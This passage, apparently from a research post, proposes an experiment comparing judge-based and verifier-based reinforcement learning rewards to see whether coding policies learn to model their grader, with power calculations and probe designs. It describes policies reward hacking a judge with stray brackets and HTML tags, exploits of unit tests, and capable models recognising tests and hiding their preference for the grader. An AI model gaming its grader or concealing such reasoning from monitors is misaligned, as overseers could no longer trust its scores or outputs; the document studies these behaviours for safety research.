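Gradient regularization penalizes steep gradients, which steers training toward solutions where small changes to the weights barely change the reward. Without any restraint, policies learned to fool the judge with stray brackets and new HTML tags. A policy could do this just by learning to add tags, so even the collapse to 1.9 percent doesn't show whether the policy represented its judge.

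Plesner and colleagues compared graders on short Python programs. Their judges saw the code and the unit tests and predicted whether each test would pass, without running the code. The best score on held-out problems was 0.900 with real tests, 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one. Each judge had only one run. A good judge can apparently train a competent programmer, but predicting test results leaves little room for subjective preference.

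Two other comparisons gave the judge more freedom. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B with a rule-based math checker, a reward model or a judge that reasons before scoring, and reported better results with the reasoning judge on both math and open-ended instructions. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) kept the checking program and added a bonus for answers that earned some reward from the program and an above-average score from the judge. The bonus generally raised response quality, measured with the same prompt the judge used in training. This shows that policies moved toward the judge's criterion, but they could have done so by habit, without modeling the judge.

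Yue and Vance came closest to running the missing experiment. They trained models on the same factual questions, using rewards from an answer key, live judges, a key with random errors, or copies of a judge's verdicts. The copies had the same effect as the live judge. When they spread the same number of wrong rejections randomly across the questions, the effect on new questions disappeared.

The result with the copies follows from how the training works. During training, a policy receives only the grader's scores (and whatever the prompt reveals about the grader), so a program that issued exactly the same scores as a judge would train the same policy. Any difference between judged and verifiable rewards must therefore come from the pattern of scores. Yue and Vance measured how that pattern affected accuracy and refusals, but did not establish whether the policies represented the grader that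 produced the scores.

### Four rewards for one model

The design that follows is a proposal, and its numbers are illustrative. Researchers would train one starting model on one set of programming tasks, with the same algorithm and number of steps, under four rewards:

| Reward | How an answer gets its score | What the comparison rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier | Unit tests | Changes that any reinforcement learning on these tasks would cause |
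| Judge | One model judge, which sees the task and the code but not the tests | (the condition of interest) |
| Noisy verifier | Test results, with random errors as large and as frequent as the judge's | Effects of noise, of wrong verdicts and of having fewer ties |
| Changing judge | A different judge every 100 steps | Effects peculiar to one judge |

Programming suits this experiment because programs can check the answers, many different answers are acceptable, and the contrastive belief test already works in this domain. The unit tests should keep their ordinary quirks, such as requiring an output format that the task doesn't state. Removing every such quirk would also remove the incentive that the case for verifiable rewards depends on.

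The noisy verifier needs the most care because a judge differs from a test suite in its tastes, its mistakes, and how rarely it gives two answers the same score. One way to remove the taste but keep the mistakes and the spread of scores is to have the judge score every group of answers, then shuffle the scores separately among the answers that pass the tests and among those that fail.

Suppose the judge scores four passing programs 9, 9, 7 and 7, giving the 9s to the programs with friendly comments. Standard GRPO turns these scores into advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. Shuffling keeps the same four advantages but assigns them to the programs at random. Averaged over many groups, friendly comments no longer raise a program's advantage, but passing the tests still does. If policies trained with this noisy verifier show as much grader-modeling as those trained with the judge, the judge's preferences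 can't be the cause.

Matching the judge's overall error rate would not be enough, because Plesner and colleagues show that errors at the same rate can have different effects when they hit a whole group at once. If the grader fails every correct answer in a group and passes every wrong one, it reverses all the comparisons. If it makes only one of these two errors, every answer gets the same reward and there is nothing to compare. Yue and Vance found that judges' verdicts varied mostly between questions, not between answers to the same question, but GRPO ignores differences between questions. Shuffling within each group preserves exactly the differences that GRPO uses, although a group with only one passing answer leaves nothing to shuffle among the passes.

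Random errors also slow learning, so a policy trained with the noisy verifier may write worse code after the same number of steps. Researchers should compare the policies after equal training and again at equal pass rates on held-out problems. Otherwise they could mistake a difference in skill for a difference in grader-modeling.

Changing the judge guards against a result that holds for only one judge model. A single judge may have an unusual preference that encourages grader-modeling, or a preference so consistent that one habit earns full reward. The policies that Liu and colleagues trained with non-reasoning judges show how closely a policy can fit a particular judge. When the judge changes, habits that suited only the old one no longer earn reward.

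The judging format should stay the same throughout the experiment. Zhang and colleagues found that asking a judge for its verdict before its critique gave the best policies in 12 of 16 comparisons. If the format changed along with the judge, researchers could not tell which change had mattered.

Before training, the experimenters should also estimate the incentive to model the grader under each reward. They could collect pairs of answers that experienced programmers consider equally good and record how often, and by how much, each grader scores one above the other. A larger effect under the judge would be weaker evidence about judged rewards in general if the chosen judge had unusually strong biases and the chosen tests had unusually few quirks.

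### Keeping exploits out

The question concerns acceptable answers, so the experiment should exclude runs with frequent exploits. A reasonable limit might be exploits in 1 percent of rewarded answers over any 50 steps. To find exploits, researchers would run a second set of tests that no grader uses and read a sample of the answers that score well with the grader but fail these tests.

Dropping whole runs can bias the comparison, though. If policies that model their judge also find its weaknesses sooner, the excluded runs will be those with the most grader-modeling, and nearly all will come from the two conditions with judges. It would be better to test the last checkpoint before exploits reach the limit and to report how many runs reached that limit.

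Preventing exploits is better still. In the experiment by Ackermann and colleagues, gradient regularization raised the judge-trained 1.5B model's accuracy from 1.9 to 67.8 percent. Any such restraint would have to apply under all four rewards. Another option is to adapt the arrangement in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* so that the judge's score counts only for programs that pass every test. This blocks most exploits, but the experiment would then test a different question, whether adding a judge to a verifier matters.

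### What to measure

The simplest measure is how often each trained policy mentions grading in its chain of thought. All the policies would solve the same held-out tasks, and a monitor that isn't told how each was trained would count the mentions. It should count guesses about hidden tests separately from guesses about a reader's reaction, because guesses about hidden tests are easily mistaken for ordinary programming. During training, every grader should receive only the final code. If the judge also received the reasoning, the policy might learn not to mention the grader there.

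Testing internal representations takes more work. Researchers could take pairs of programs that both pass the tests and train a probe, a simple classifier on the policy's activations, to predict which one the judge scores higher. A successful probe proves little by itself. Yue and Vance used activations from untrained models to predict which questions the judge-trained models would later refuse. A probe fitted to the judge's verdicts ranked a refused question above an answered one about 93 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent for a probe fitted without those verdicts.

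The researchers would therefore measure how much better the probe does on judge-trained policies than on the starting model and on policies trained with the noisy verifier. They would then strengthen or weaken the representation the probe found and check whether the policy's code changes, because a representation that the policy never uses isn't grader-modeling.

The main result would come from the contrastive belief test, which compares two copies of a model given opposite beliefs about the grader. Each policy would need two versions of the test. One set of documents would describe the grader as a program that scores double quotes above single ones, and the other as a language model with the same preference. In both versions, users would want the opposite of what the grader prefers.

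Both versions are necessary because training may not teach a policy what kind of grader it had. A judge-trained policy could act as if hidden tests had scored its code, since that is usual for programming tasks. It might then respond strongly to documents about a program but not to documents about a judge. Using both versions also tests the claim that the two kinds of reward produce different failures. If that claim is right, each policy should respond more to documents about its own kind of grader.

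### What each view predicts

The entries in this table refer to the gap in the grader's favor, measured as a change from the starting model and averaged over the two versions of the test:

| Reward | Judged rewards pay for predicting the judge | Verifiable rewards do this as much or more | Training leaves habits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier | Small increase | Largest increase, or equal to the judge's | Little change, perhaps some increase if the tests vary a lot between tasks |
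| Judge | Large increase | No larger than with the verifier | Little change, although the code fits the judge's taste |
| Noisy verifier | Same as the verifier | Same as the verifier or slightly smaller | Same as the verifier |
| Changing judge | Larger than with the verifier, probably smaller than with one judge | No larger than with one judge | Little change, and the code's style shifts after each replacement |

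Comparing the judge with the noisy verifier is the decisive test of the first view. A gap that grows under the judge but not the noisy verifier would be strong evidence that a judge's taste leads policies to follow graders. If the gap grows equally under both, the more likely cause is constant small differences in reward among good answers, which none of the three views predicts.

Small gaps alone wouldn't support the view that training leaves habits. The judge-trained policies must also have learned to write what the judge prefers, or there is no learned behavior for habits to explain. The researchers can check this by having the judge compare programs written before and after training, using only programs that pass the tests. If the judge prefers the later programs and the contrastive gap hasn't changed, the policies learned what the judge prefers without their behavior coming to depend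 on beliefs about it. A probe could then show whether the policies had a fixed estimate of the judge's scores or only habits.

The predictions for the changing judge assume that the policy has no information about which judge is scoring it. They would change if each prompt included a code identifying the current judge. Proponents of the habit view would then expect more grader-modeling than with a single judge, because one habit would no longer fit all the prompts. The other conditions would also need codes, assigned at random, so that prompts looked the same across conditions.

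### How many runs

Højmark and colleagues took about 300 samples from each copy of a model. If a copy uses double quotes about half the time, the standard error of its rate is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 300), or about 2.9 points. A gap compares two copies, so its 95 percent margin is about 8 points. The difference between two gaps, such as the judge's and the verifier's, involves four copies:

1.96 × √(4 × 0.25 / 300) ≈ 0.113

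That margin of about 11 points would be narrow enough to detect the 53-point rise that Højmark and colleagues measured after training that rewarded cheating. A judge's preference for one acceptable style over another would probably have a much smaller effect.

The calculation covers only two particular policies. Two training runs with the same reward and different random seeds can produce different policies, and more samples from each policy don't reduce that difference. Let t be the standard deviation of the gap between such runs, k the number of runs per reward and n the number of samples per copy. With rates near 50 percent, the margin becomes

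1.96 × √((2 / k) × (t² + 1 / (2n)))

The table gives the margins if t is 10 points:

| Runs per reward | 300 samples per copy | 1,200 samples per copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 points | 28 points |
| 4 | 15 points | 14 points |
| 8 | 11 points | 10 points |
| 16 | 7 points | 7 points |

Quadrupling the samples narrows the margin for single runs by only 2 points, while quadrupling the runs halves it. The true margins are somewhat wider when there are few runs, because the researchers have to estimate t from those same runs.

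The spread could well be larger than 10 points. In one of Yue and Vance's settings, five runs with the same judge produced policies that refused from 10 to 68 percent of the former-state capitals they had known. That range suggests a standard deviation of about 25 points. Refusal rates are a different measure from contrastive gaps, but if the gaps varied as much, eight runs per reward would still leave a margin of about 25 points. A short pilot with the verifier alone would give an estimate of t before the full experiment.

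It is harder to test whether each policy responds more to documents about its own kind of grader. That comparison involves eight copies, so sampling error alone gives a margin of 16 points for single runs. The predictions above are about the average over both versions of the test, which has a sampling margin of 8 points.

With eight runs per reward, the experiment needs 32 training runs. Plesner and colleagues used about 64 GPU-hours for each run of their 8-billion-parameter models, so 32 runs would take roughly 2,000 GPU-hours, not counting the judges. Each trained policy then needs 12 copies if researchers use both described graders and three style choices, or 384 copies in all. Using one style would reduce the total to 128, which is worth considering because extra styles mostly reduce sampling error and training runs are the scarcer resource.

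### Where the measurements could fail

A capable model may recognize that it is being tested. Højmark and colleagues show a transcript in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 treated a stated conflict between grader and user as a test, and submitted the code that users supposedly preferred. Planting the beliefs through training makes this less likely, and the researchers found no clear instance of a model doubting the planted facts in its answers. But the risk grows with capability, and it would distort the comparison most if it differed between rewards. If judge-trained policies are better at imagining how an evaluator reads their work, they might also hide their preference for the grader more often, which would shrink the gap in the condition where it should grow under the first view. Counting how often models say they suspect a test under each reward would catch some of these cases.

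Models can also learn the planted facts but not use them during tasks. Højmark and colleagues found in early experiments that models answered direct questions about the facts correctly but ignored them while coding. They made the facts more prominent by leaving ordinary text out of the training mix and dropping a prefix that had marked the documents, but recall stayed low on some tasks. If a belief affects only a fifth of a policy's answers, a gap that would otherwise be 50 points appears as 10, which is less than the sampling margin for a single pair of runs. If it affects a fifth of the answers under one reward and three-fifths under another, the gaps appear as 10 and 30 points even when the policies are equally reward-seeking. The experiment should therefore report, for each reward, how often policies recall the facts during the tasks.

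Unstated reasoning is less of a problem for the contrastive test, which uses only the code, than for the count of remarks about grading, since a policy can learn to reason about its grader without writing that reasoning down. The count is useful mainly when it agrees with the other two measures.

The hardest choice is the size of the model. An 8-billion-parameter model is small enough to train dozens of times, but it may be too weak to model a grader under any reward. Yue and Vance's models of about that size picked up their judges' broad tendencies and little else. If all four rewards left such a model's gap unchanged, the result would fit the habit view, but it could also mean that the model is unable to model a grader.

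A positive control can separate these explanations. Researchers could train one version of the small model to please its grader, as Højmark and colleagues did with gpt-oss-120b. If the test can't detect this aim, it can't detect a weaker effect of ordinary training either. If it can, researchers can interpret a null result from ordinary training knowing that the method at least works at this size, though larger models might behave differently.

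Running the experiment on gpt-oss-120b would avoid most doubts about ability, because the contrastive test already works on it and training that rewarded cheating is known to change its gap. However, OpenAI had already trained the model with reinforcement learning, and it leaned toward the grader before any further training. That earlier training could hide the effect of another thousand steps, whichever grader supplied the reward. The best starting point would be a large model with no earlier reinforcement learning, but it would first need enough training, without a grader, to write working code and reason at length.
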